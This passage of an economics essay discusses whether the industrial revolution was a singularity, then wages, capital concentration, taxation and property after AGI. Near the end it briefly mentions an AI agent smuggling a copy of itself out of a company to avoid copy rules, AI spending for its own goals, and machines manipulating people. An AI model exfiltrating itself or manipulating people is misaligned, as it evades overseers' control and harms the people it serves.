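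The dates are also a problem for the claim that the industrial revolution was a singularity. The economic historian DeLong, discussing Shalizi's post, described two stages, one from 1750 to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and one from 1870 to 2010 that set the pattern for what follows. He wrote that even in the oldest professions, the rhythm of work is now almost unrecognisable. *The Singularity*, a piece on the science fiction writer Terry Bisson's website, is closer to Shalizi's dating. It treats later inventions as refinements of earlier ones, with the Saturn V rocket refining the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the iPod refining the wind-up record player. Either way, the change lasted a century or more, so Transpolitica's limit of about a decade would exclude it. Each generation also had time to learn the world it grew up in.

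### Firms as superhuman minds

In the debate between Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan wrote that people can "already produce superintelligences", meaning firms and the larger groups that firms can form. In the Second World War, companies and workers in the market economies formed a huge organization to produce weapons and soldiers, and most of it dissolved once the threat had gone. Later, enough of them joined up to reach the Moon, then turned to other work. Sullivan conceded that no superhuman consciousness was involved, since a chief executive is only a person. But judging by superhuman accomplishments, he thought the singularity had already happened or was under way.

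Vinge recalled that at an AI conference in 1982, an audience member said the Metaman version of the singularity, the merger of people and machines, had happened centuries ago.

A large firm can do things that no individual could, but it does not meet Good's requirement of surpassing the cleverest person at everything. A thousand employees will not necessarily write a better poem than one good poet, and they still think at the speed of human brains. To double its thinking, a firm has to hire and train more people, which makes it a poor candidate for an intelligence explosion.

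Hanson pointed out in the same debate that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years until about a century ago, without brains getting faster. Larger populations, better tools and better organisation can apparently produce this by themselves, so the acceleration of the industrial era is not evidence that a superhuman mind had arrived.

Sullivan's superhuman minds also depend on money, contracts and law. If Parliament had abolished contract law in 1850, it would have prevented this kind of singularity.

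### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson has compared past and future transitions quantitatively. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he defined a singularity as an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, followed by uneven and dizzyingly fast change. He thought the industrial revolution was clearly "worthy of the name", and that the start of farming was too. He divided human history into eras in which output, or population for the earliest times, doubled at a roughly steady rate.

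| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |

The doubling time for hunting and gathering comes from population growth. Over 2 million years, about 10,000 protohumans became about 4 million modern humans. That 400-fold increase is a little under nine doublings, so each took about 230,000 years, which Hanson rounded up.

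To forecast the next era, Hanson assumed that it would speed growth up by about as much as the last two did. Dividing the world economy's 15-year doubling time by those speed-ups, 60 and 250, gives three months and about three weeks. Hanson's own estimate was shorter, "a week to a month". It seems to rest on his 1998 paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, where he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In the version he preferred, industry by itself doubles output every 6.3 years, and the world economy takes 15 only because the change from farming is still incomplete. The speed-ups in that version are 246 and 144. Dividing 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by these gives a next doubling time of 1.3 or 2.3 weeks.

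Robin Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that if a singularity were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs. Two years later, it might have grown a million-fold, or about twenty doublings. He still expected the new economy to have rents, wages and debts, much like the society he later described in *The Age of Em*.

### How much two transitions can tell us

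This forecast's main weakness is that it relies on two examples. Hanson assumed that each new speed-up is a draw from one unchanging distribution. Even if that is true, a third draw is equally likely to be the lowest, middle or highest of the three, so it falls between the other two only a third of the time. He added a third example by counting the growth of animal brains before humans, when the largest brain doubled in size about every 34 million years. That gave him a doubling time of 2.1 weeks, but brain size is not economic output. The draws also can't be used to predict whether there will be another transition.

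The result depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson also fitted a version with an extra era, starting around 1730, in which output doubled every 58 years. It fitted the data almost as well as his preferred version, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7 per cent, but its forecasts for the next doubling time ran from about 18 days to four years. Four years is about 160 times as long as 1.3 weeks. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) had given a range of one month to four years in June 1998. By December 2000, Hanson claimed only that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time in days.

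Hanson's preferred model also predicted the timing poorly. If the industrial era had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Hanson reported this himself, and noted that a comparison with the era of brain growth gave 2072.

In the one case where we can check it, the method would have done better than a forecast of no change. Someone in 1700 who knew about the switch to farming, and expected the next switch to be as large, would have divided farming's doubling time of 900 years by 250 and forecast a new doubling time of 3.6 years. The actual figure was about 15 years, so the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of four. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of sixty.

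The data are poor too. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced some widely used population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC back to one speculative paragraph in an old book. Hanson's series uses the same estimates. Garfinkel was mainly testing a rival idea, that growth had been speeding up smoothly since farming began, and found very little support for it. He thought the industrial revolution might equally well have been a one-off.

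Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, defended a version of smooth acceleration. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate = s × y^B,

where y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. On a suitable graph, the farming and industrial revolutions shrink to gentle undulations in one long trend. The same trend reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, which Roodman knew to be physically impossible. He took it as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

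If Roodman is right, the industrial revolution was part of an acceleration that began thousands of years earlier, and it is hard to say why it should count as a singularity when other centuries do not. But in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman said that when he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance of output as high as that of 1820. He therefore accepted that growth may have accelerated in bursts.

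In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) argued that productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by roughly constant amounts for long periods, and that these amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. So the industrial era contains one break, three breaks or part of a smooth curve, depending on what researchers measure and which model they fit.

### What happened to institutions

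These curves don't show whether people still married or went to court. Examples from Britain and the rest of Europe show a mixed record between about 1700 and 1950.

| Institution | Around 1700 | Around 1950 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Courts enforced bargains, and English workers who left a job early could go to jail | Courts enforced bargains, and leaving a job early was at most a civil matter | Persisted |
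| Marriage | Usually for life, with an English husband controlling most of his wife's property | Still usual, but wives owned property and courts granted divorces | Persisted on new terms |
| The state | Raised taxes, held trials and fought wars | Also ran schools, pensions and health services | Persisted and grew |
| The household | Many families lived and worked in the same place | Most people went out to work | Changed function |
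| Monarchy | Most monarchs governed or shared in governing | Most remaining monarchs performed ceremonies | Changed function or disappeared |
| Serfdom | Tied many peasants in central and eastern Europe to a lord | None | Disappeared |
| Guild monopolies | Guilds decided who could practise many urban trades | Few, though doctors and lawyers still needed licences | Mostly disappeared |

The institutions now associated with capitalism did best. From 1844, British law let people form a company by registering it, and from 1855 shareholders could limit their liability for its debts. Millions of people who had worked on family farms or in their own cottages took jobs for wages. Private property remained as important as before, even though the great landed estates lost much of their importance.

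It is less clear that industry caused the disappearances. France abolished its guilds in 1791, when it had few factories. Serfdom had largely died out in England by 1600, long before the steam engine, and Russia freed its serfs in 1861, decades before its main period of industrial growth. British monarchs lost much of their power in the settlement after the revolution of 1688. Industry may have contributed indirectly, since Russia's reform followed its defeat in the Crimean War by countries with better weapons and transport. Industry most clearly displaced the household as a workplace, because power looms needed a water wheel or a steam engine and weavers had to leave home to use them.

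New institutions also appeared alongside those that survived. Trade unions, compulsory schools and state pensions barely existed in 1700 and were ordinary by 1950. Someone from 1700 might have found a pension fund harder to understand than the disappearance of guilds.

### What people foresaw and what they could learn

Roodman wrote that people hardly foresaw either the farming or the industrial revolution, though he offered no evidence for this. The best-known economists of the industrial revolution's early decades mostly fit his description. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's first commercial steam engines began work. He understood how dividing the work could multiply a pin factory's output, but he thought a country could eventually acquire its "full complement of riches" and stop growing. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would keep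 pressing on the food supply, just before Britain began to show that population and incomes could both keep growing.

The French philosopher Condorcet made better predictions. While hiding from the revolutionary government in 1793 and 1794, he wrote that science would lengthen lives, that women would gain equal rights, and that savings funds based on the mathematics of probability would support people in old age. We remember him partly because he was right about so much, but many people were writing about the future, and some were likely to get several things right by chance.

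People who failed to predict industrial society might still have been able to understand it. Better evidence on whether they could comes from people who moved between preindustrial and industrial societies within one lifetime. Fukuzawa Yukichi, a Japanese samurai who had learned about Western science from Dutch books, visited Europe as an interpreter in 1862. In his autobiography, he recalled finding machines easier to understand than institutions. He wanted to know who paid for the hospitals and how the post office worked. He could not see how members of Parliament whom his hosts described as enemies could eat at the same table. It took him a long time to understand these things, but he did, and he then explained Western institutions to Japanese readers in a bestselling book.

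Millions of villagers who moved to industrial cities went through something similar to Fukuzawa's experience. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson supposed that our economy would stupefy a Roman merchant. It probably would at first, but Fukuzawa's experience suggests that the merchant could adjust. The industrial revolution was therefore not a singularity by the incomprehensibility criterion, since unaugmented people who had grown up before it could learn how the new society worked.

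### The difference that unchanged minds make

A defender of the criterion can also argue, as Mowshowitz does, that humans remained the most capable agents throughout the industrial revolution. Vinge thought the best analogy for the coming change was the step from natural selection to human thought, and nothing in industrial history was as large. Factories changed people's daily work, but people still designed the machines, ran the firms and wrote the laws.

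The institutions also still needed people. Owners could not run a mill without workers, and governments needed taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. This gave people some power over the systems that Shalizi described. They could strike, and they could change the rules, as Parliament did in 1833 when it limited children's hours in textile mills and sent inspectors to enforce the limit. Hanson noted in IEEE Spectrum that even after two centuries of mechanisation, about two-thirds of income in rich countries went directly to wages, because human time and attention were still scarce.

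Contracts and wages may have survived the steam engine because employers and governments still depended on people, so their survival is not enough reason to assume they would also survive superhuman machines. Nor is there enough reason to conclude that they would fail without that dependence, since it never ended during the period.

The reply is a weaker defense of the criterion itself, because it distinguishes the industrial revolution from a singularity by whose minds were the most capable, which concerns the cause of the change. Someone who relies on it has more or less accepted Good's definition and treats incomprehensibility as a likely consequence of superhuman minds rather than part of what "singularity" means.

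The strict criterion excludes the industrial revolution without mentioning machines. But then the clearest historical example of technology overturning institutions no longer counts as a singularity, so it is not evidence of what a singularity would do to wages or courts. The looser definition, which only requires that earlier generations would have found the change unimaginable, includes the industrial revolution. Under that definition, wage labour and the business corporation spread across most of the world during a singularity.

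## Wages and jobs when machines can do all the work

Wage labour survived the steam engine at a time when mills still needed workers. It gets work done, gives most households a share of what the economy produces, and gives employees some influence over their terms because they can threaten to stop working. If machines could do every job, wage labour might keep some of these functions and lose others.

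### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) assumed that AGI arrives, meaning that computers can do any economically valuable work given enough computing power, or "compute". He also assumed that compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit. For physical work, compute means both the computing and the energy used to run the machines.

As an economy grows, it needs more of what Restrepo called bottleneck work. If the amount of this work stayed fixed while output kept rising, its price would rise without limit. His examples include policing, producing food and energy, and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed without holding back growth or becoming extremely expensive. He suggested that this includes crafts, literature, hospitality, judicial work and perhaps academic economics. It seems odd to count policing but not judging as a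 bottleneck, since a growing economy will presumably have more disputes, but he meant the examples only as illustrations.

Suppose only people grow food and machines do everything else. As compute expands, there is more of everything except food, so food becomes more expensive until owners of compute can earn more by growing it than by doing anything else. The same would happen with every other bottleneck, including code checking, which now limits software output. People may still do some of this bottleneck work alongside machines. Some supplementary work may also remain entirely human, because the compute needed to replace people has more valuable uses.

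Once machines do all the bottleneck work, people and compute no longer multiply each other's output. In a simple economy before AGI, output might be √(Q × L), where Q is compute and L is labour. If compute grows fourfold, output doubles and so does the wage, because each worker has more to work with. In the simplest version of Restrepo's economy after AGI, output is instead

Y = A × (Q + c × L),

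where A is what one unit of compute produces and c is the amount of compute needed to replace one worker. (In the full model, c differs between skills, and there is another term for work that stays entirely human.) An extra worker now adds A × c however much compute there is, so that is what a competitive employer will pay. If replacing an accountant takes compute that could earn $200 a day elsewhere, the accountant earns $200 a day. The wage stays above zero because compute has other uses, but it stops rising with the economy. People in entirely human jobs earn less than the cost of replacing them, since employers would automate the work if they earned more.

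Labour's share of income then depends on how much compute there is. If all human work is equivalent to one unit of compute and machines supply 999 units, people produce 0.1 per cent of output and earn the same share of income. If machines later supply 9,999 units, that share falls to 0.01 per cent, even though wages have not fallen. As compute grows without limit, the share tends to zero.

It could take a long time to fall that far. Restrepo put the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, using an estimate from 2023, and a person's brainpower at between 10^15 and 10^18. If replacing people takes as much computing as their brains do, replacing all eight billion would take at least 8,000 times the world's capacity. For machines to do the work of 999 times that many people, capacity would have to double 23 times using the lower brain figure, or 33 times using the higher.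 But machines don't have to work like brains, and might do the same jobs with much less computing.

### The level of wages

Restrepo was more optimistic about the level of wages than about their share of income. He argued that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before any automation. If a representative one per cent of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as they did before. In a perfectly competitive economy, nobody can raise total output by moving workers around, so these workers must already produce at least that much where they are, and competitive employers pay them accordingly.

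The argument applies only to total wages, so a particular surgeon or programmer could still lose heavily. Restrepo noted that it also fails if the zone needs scarce land or energy, because its residents would have to outbid the owners of machines for them. He replied that the combined income from labour, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labour. However, a tenant who owns no land might not share in that increase.

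In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) concluded that wages collapse when machines can do every task. This result and Restrepo's can both be true, despite the apparent contradiction, because they use different points of comparison. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines already do about 61 per cent of tasks at the start, and by their formula a worker earns about 1.4 units of output. After the collapse, the worker earns 0.5, which is also what a worker would earn in their model if machines could do nothing. Pay could therefore fall by almost two-thirds from its present level without breaking Restrepo's guarantee.

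Restrepo's own model allows for similar drops. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, a group's wage falls suddenly when machines become able to do the last task that only its members could do. If compute is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages keep rising, although some workers are worse off for a while.

Pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If an economy doubles in size while labour's share falls from 60 to 45 per cent, total wages still rise by half. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the declining labour share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, and argues that more automation would raise wages further in all twelve industrialised countries it examines. But its data come from economies where plenty of work still required people, so they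 are weak evidence about wages after AGI.

### How wide the range of human tasks is

Restrepo assumed that machines can eventually do everything, while Korinek and Suh examined what happens if machines cannot. They divided work into very small tasks and ranked the tasks by complexity. Their preferred measure of complexity was the amount of computation a machine needs to do the task. Automation starts with the simplest tasks and moves up the ranking.

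If human tasks have a maximum complexity, as the brain's finite capacity suggests, machines will eventually pass it and wages will collapse. If there is no maximum, some work will always remain for people, and wages can rise forever if enough difficult tasks are left at each stage. If too few are left, wages will still eventually collapse. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases.

| Assumption about tasks | What happens to wages |
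|---|---|
| No maximum complexity, with machines taking over about 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2 per cent a year |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of harder ones remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

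Wages can collapse before machines can do everything, because the share of tasks machines can do may grow faster than the supply of machines. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital (machines and other equipment) for each unit of labour, so capital is 4.6/5.6, or 82 per cent, of the total. If machines can do more than 82 per cent of tasks, there is not enough capital to do them all, and some people have to work at tasks that machines can also do. Employers then pay a worker no more than they would pay for the equivalent machine. If capital doubled first, the threshold would rise to 90 per cent.

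Korinek and Suh accepted the common claim that technology has always created new jobs, but held that these jobs recombine old elementary tasks. Prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI systems, consists of deciding what one wants, writing, reading and judging the result. Machines that could do each of these tasks could do a new job made up of them as soon as somebody invented it.

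An endless supply of human tasks might not protect wages either. When Korinek and Suh modelled this case with a fixed supply of a resource, such as minerals, that earned a tenth of income, wages peaked after about 10 years, and labour was no longer scarce by year 25. The fixed supply limited how many machines people could profitably build, so the stock of machines eventually failed to keep up with automation.

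Nobody knows how many difficult tasks there are, so we cannot tell from these simulations which case to expect. But they show that people could still be well paid even if machines did nearly everything.

### Comparative advantage and machines with copies

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could still have jobs even if machines can do every task. His argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that people and countries gain by specialising in whatever requires them to give up the least other work. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals.

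In Smith's example, an AI can use a unit of compute to carry out a medical appointment worth $1,000 or to do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. If the AI sees the patient, it produces only $1,000, and the doctor has to find other work, at which she is presumably less productive.

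The example includes only one unit of compute. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objected that comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that fail with strong AI. One is that a worker who takes one job must give up another. The investor cannot type and make deals at once, but the owner of a program can run a second copy. If another unit of compute costs $50, the machine can do both jobs, and its appointment costs only $50. If a human appointment does a fifth as much good as the machine's, it is worth at most $10, so the doctor's comparative advantage in medicine no longer protects her income.

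Smith rejected the claim that compute will become too cheap for his argument to work. He said that people must still choose how to use compute, however much there is, and that a richer society also wants more from AI, which would raise the value of compute in its best uses without limit. He added that the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, so compute may stay scarce for reasons that do not apply to human workers.

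This answer works only while supply fails to keep up with demand. If a unit of compute costs $50 and earns $2,000, investors will build more until the gap closes. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant level even though the economy keeps growing, which is why wages stop rising. He also considered a comparison with international trade, in which people would be a small country trading with a large one. A large enough country can make both traded goods itself and set their relative price, so its small partner may gain from trading but cannot charge more than that price.

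When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had called well-paid work possible, not certain. It would depend on limits to AI that did not also limit people. He worried most about energy and land, which both people and data centres need, and he favoured laws to stop AI from using too much of them. As a warning, he discussed horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things. After motor vehicles arrived, people had more profitable uses for the city land and human labour that horses required.

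*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues more generally that comparative advantage keeps some human labour valuable but does not determine wages or the number of jobs. In the $10 example, there might be no job at all, because an employer also has to pay for premises, insurance and supervision, and would not hire the doctor if these cost $12 per appointment.

### Work that people want from people

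Human workers might do better where customers specifically want a human. The economist Daniel Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, gave the example of chess, which by 2022 was more popular than it had been for decades, even though Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov. Spectators care about what a human can achieve, and might likewise prefer a race between athletes to a faster one between robots. Susskind added that a dying patient may want company from someone who can feel their suffering. Some people also believe that a human should make certain decisions, such as sentencing a criminal, even if a machine would make them better.

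Korinek and Suh used the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as that of priests and judges. With enough of these jobs, labour could stay scarce and wages could keep growing even after machines were able to do everything. If people in the economy with 999 units of machine work spent a tenth of all income on services from other people, labour would earn about a hundred times what it could earn by competing with machines.

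But a customer who paid that price for a human therapist could instead have had a machine with about a hundred times the compute needed to match one. Restrepo thought enough compute could make up for a missing human touch. He imagined an AI therapist that was always available and knew the patient perfectly, and asked whether parents would refuse a sick child superhuman medical care because it came from a machine. This argument is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want to recover, but less so for a chess final or a funeral, where the human is part of what people come for.

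In an experiment reported in *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), customers showed no such preference. Participants designed simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent over three rounds. A second AI designed games without human help, sending the same agent a single set of instructions for each. Customers then said how much of their bonus money they would pay to play each improved game instead of the plain original. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the humans'. Games by professionals in creative industries also did worse than the AI's.

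The researchers labeled each game as human- or AI-designed for some customers but not for others. The AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones without labels and 6.0 cents more with them, and the gap between those two figures could easily be chance. Customers without labels could not tell the two kinds apart. Labels also did not help the human-designed games when customers knew that their money would go to the designer.

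This is good evidence against assuming that a "made by humans" label will save creative jobs. But the customers played for about a minute and never met the designers, and an AI wrote the code even for the human-designed games. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledged that the results may not extend to markets with stars, such as music, or to customers who know the producer. A downloaded game also differs from a chess match, which people watch to see humans play.

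Human work might still sell as a status symbol. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) describes how abundance can make people compete harder for things nobody can mass-produce, if buyers can verify that a human made them. The paper's evidence is thin so far, and its example is Cara, a portfolio site for artists that bans AI-generated work. Cara suggests that some people want a separate market for human art, but not that they will keep paying more for it.

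Tastes may also change. Susskind suggested that people might one day value music because a machine had composed it, drawing on far more human experience than any one person could have. He thought moral objections to automation would last only if they did not depend on results. For example, someone who wants human judges because they currently make better decisions would have to change their mind if machines became better at judging.

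### What would be left of wage labour

Wage labour could disappear almost entirely if machines cost less than feeding and housing the workers they replaced, and if few customers cared who did the work. Employers could not pay people enough to live on, and anyone without another income would be in serious trouble. If Restrepo is right about total wages, and land and energy stay affordable, people could instead keep contracts, workplaces and salaries, and jobs would still serve many of the same purposes for those who lived on their salaries.

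In an economy with 999 units of machine work for every unit of human work, 99.9 per cent of income would go to the owners of compute. Anyone who wanted more than a small share would need to own some compute or receive money from those who did. Restrepo suggested a universal income or public ownership of compute. If half of all workers went on strike, output would fall by 0.05 per cent. Restrepo wrote that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in an AGI world "we would not be missed". Workers could hardly demand higher wages by threatening to leave, and they would lose some political power for the same reason.

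In that case, wage labour would survive but lose most of its role in distributing income, much as the British crown survives without most of its former power. A salary that paid the rent would still matter to the person receiving it. If demand for human company, skill or judgment were strong and lasting, wages would still distribute a large part of income. Even then, workers would have less bargaining power than coal miners or train drivers once had, because a strike by priests or chess players would not interrupt the supply of electricity or goods.

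## Property, firms and markets among minds that can be copied

If wages shrink to a tiny share of total income, most people's prospects will depend on who owns the machines. Several writers expect ownership to matter more after AGI than ever before, and expect today's rich families to keep most of it.

### How today's owners could stay ahead

In January 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander replied to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, which argued that capital would matter more than ever after AGI. Capital here means things like factories, data centres and software, along with the money to buy them. At present it is surprisingly hard to turn money into results. An investor who wants a breakthrough has to find a rare researcher, recognise her ability and persuade her to work on the investor's project. Once the best researcher is a program, anyone who can pay for the computers can run a copy. An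 investor could also start hundreds of companies run by such copies without looking for a single founder. People without capital could no longer catch up in the usual way, by being exceptionally good at something.

In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander summarised why the distribution of wealth might freeze after a singularity. Everyone would get about equally good investment advice from AI, so everyone would earn about the same return. If fortunes of $1 billion and $10,000 both grew a thousandfold, to $1 trillion and $10 million, the larger would still be 100,000 times the smaller, whether the growth took a century or a year.

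This works only if people also save the same share of their income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted that they would. The French economist Thomas Piketty had claimed that inequality tends to keep growing unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it. Trammell and Patel thought he was wrong about the past, because extra capital loses value when there are too few workers to use it. Machines that need no workers would remove this check on inequality.

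Trammell and Patel argued that after full automation, income inequality would level off only if everyone paid the same tax rate, avoided sudden losses, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Even then, it could be extreme. In their example, it levels off at a Gini coefficient of 0.95. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has all of it. It is 0.42 in the United States, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

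If all of a household's income comes from capital, and it earns a return r and saves a share s of that income, its wealth grows at a rate of s × r a year. This table shows how different saving rates affect households that each start with $100,000.

| Share of income saved | Return | Growth in wealth | Wealth after 20 years | Spending in the first year | Yearly spending after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
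| 50% | 30% | 15% a year | $1.6 million | $15,000 | $245,000 |
| 90% | 30% | 27% a year | $11.9 million | $3,000 | $357,000 |
| 90% | 35% | 31.5% a year | $23.9 million | $3,500 | $837,000 |

The second household ends up about seven times as rich as the first, but it starts out spending a fifth as much and takes about 16 years to catch up. No household in the table becomes poor. The household that saves half its income ends up 16 times as rich as it began, but its share of the economy shrinks.

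The third household ends up twice as rich as the second by earning a slightly higher return. Trammell and Patel expected rich investors to have this advantage, because the fastest-growing companies are often private and sell shares only to large investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. AI could narrow the gap if it made such companies easier to value or helped small savers pool their money, but Trammell and Patel did not expect the gap to close.

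What people own also matters. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or chips. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, while the bottom half own 1 per cent.

On this account, nearly everything would eventually belong to the descendants of people who started rich, saved most of their income, took well-judged risks and stopped their heirs from spending the money. In the past, a family that squandered its fortune could earn another, but the loss would be permanent if nobody could earn much by working.

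Alexander gave an example that fits poorly with his claim that wealth shares would stay fixed. Suppose everyone receives a universal basic income of $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who invests half has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spends it all has only the next payment. Alexander suggested that the largest gap might eventually be between people who were alive at the transition and people born centuries later, who had missed the compounding.

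He also considered large families, which have broken up many fortunes, but thought this would matter less when returns are very high. That is true of an heir's absolute wealth, since at 27 per cent a year a quarter of a fortune grows to the size of the original fortune in under six years. But everyone else's wealth is growing too, so each of four heirs still owns only a quarter of the parent's share of the economy.

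In this case, the economy would grow explosively while today's class structure stayed intact. That would count as a singularity by Good's definition, but people would still live on income from what they owned, as some Victorian widows lived on railway shares.

### Taxes and falling returns

Trammell and Patel's main remedy was a steep, progressive global tax on capital. They thought democracies might find redistribution easier, because governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work. Alexander thought voters would quite likely insist on some such redistribution. If a tax lowered the return on a fortune below the growth rate of the economy, the owner's share would shrink even if they saved everything. For example, if the economy grew by 27 per cent a year and a tax of one-third cut the owner's return from 30 to 20 per cent, the owner's share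 of the economy would halve about every 12 years. The government would have to invest the revenue, or give it to people who would invest it, or the economy's growth would slow too.

Capital can also leave. Trammell and Patel imagined an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who puts all new investment into the one with the lower tax. If the return is 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years, and if the return is 100 per cent, after about seven months. A tax haven that grew this quickly might soon be too powerful for other countries to threaten.

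In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepted that capital's share of income might rise a lot, but doubted that capital would accumulate without limit, because rapid progress makes old machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want another 3 per cent for waiting, a new machine has to earn more than 33 per cent a year. Capital can accumulate endlessly only if every additional machine earns more than that, however many already exist.

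This is a good objection to endless accumulation but a weaker one to concentrated ownership. In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey suggested that even in an economy that had stopped growing, the most patient families would end up owning the capital. If investments return 3 per cent, someone who is content with 3 per cent will keep them, while someone who wants 5 per cent will sell them and spend the money.

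Albrecht also argued that workers would pay for the tax through lower wages. Suppose savers insist on 4 per cent after tax. If the government takes half of their return, they will fund only projects that earn at least 8 per cent before tax. Projects that would have earned 6 per cent are never built, so workers have fewer machines, produce less and earn less. A worldwide tax would not prevent this, since savers who cannot move their money abroad can still spend it. Albrecht's argument concerns the decades in which labour still matters, and it is strong for that period. It is much weaker once wages are only a tiny part of income, although the tax would still slow growth. Trammell and Patel thought the tax was worth the slower growth.

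They later added that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving. But it would not stop ownership from concentrating, and they cared about ownership partly because it brings power.

Other critics asked whether the inequality would matter. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the analyst Ben Thompson wondered why people would need to own the robots if robots met all their material wants. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he would happily let others own galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and his family never aged. Thompson also found it odd to imagine machines with such abilities still obeying humans and the property law of 2025, and Mowshowitz shared this more basic doubt.

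### Assumptions about property and persons

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but only if several unstated ones are added. These are that humans remain the main owners of capital and keep making sensible decisions about it while surrounded by more capable minds, and that everyone respects private property on any scale, up to whole galaxies. He quoted Yudkowsky, who compared relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

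The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a fuller version of this argument in February 2026. Economists reduce a complicated world to a few quantities and equations. Kulveit thought the mathematics was usually right but that the main task was choosing what to include. In his view, economists had made those choices for an economy of humans.

Property is his most important example. Most models assume that owners' rights are clear and secure, which also assumes a good deal about who governs. In practice, owning something often means having an entry in a government or company database. The entry is valuable only while a state can notice violations, has enough force to correct them and is willing to act as an independent referee. French families who had bought Russian imperial bonds still had their certificates after the Bolsheviks cancelled the debt in 1918, but nobody would pay them. If machines did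 the policing and fighting after AGI, a claim to own half of them would depend on whether they, or whoever commanded them, accepted it.

Firms might also change radically. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because telling an employee what to do is often cheaper than negotiating a contract for every task. A firm grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from someone else. AI could greatly reduce both costs. If bargaining became almost free, millions of small contracts might replace a car company. If thousands of copies of one manager could coordinate perfectly, a single firm might take over the whole industry. Coase's theory would still apply in either case, but we can't use it to predict which to expect.

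Markets also depend on being able to count the participants. An auction works because separate bidders compete. If 10,000 copies of one program take part, it is unclear whether they count as 10,000 bidders or one. They might all keep their bids low without communicating, because each knows how the others think.

Lawyers could try to make rules about what counts as one participant when minds can be copied. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, called an A-corp. An agent that copied itself would have to give the copy permissions and a share of the company's assets, so making copies would have a cost. Vinge similarly compared posthuman minds to business corporations. An agent could still try to smuggle a copy of itself out of the company, and the rule would help only if somebody could detect that.

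The idea of a consumer also becomes less clear. Economists usually assume that profits eventually reach people, who spend them on things they want. If an AI owned capital and bought computing power to pursue its own goals, that spending would arguably be consumption. Output could then rise sharply while hardly any of it went to humans. People's purchases might also become a poor guide to what is good for them. Kulveit compared people dealing with much more capable machines to a five-year-old, whose parents can change what the child wants by persuasion, trickery or taking the child somewhere new.

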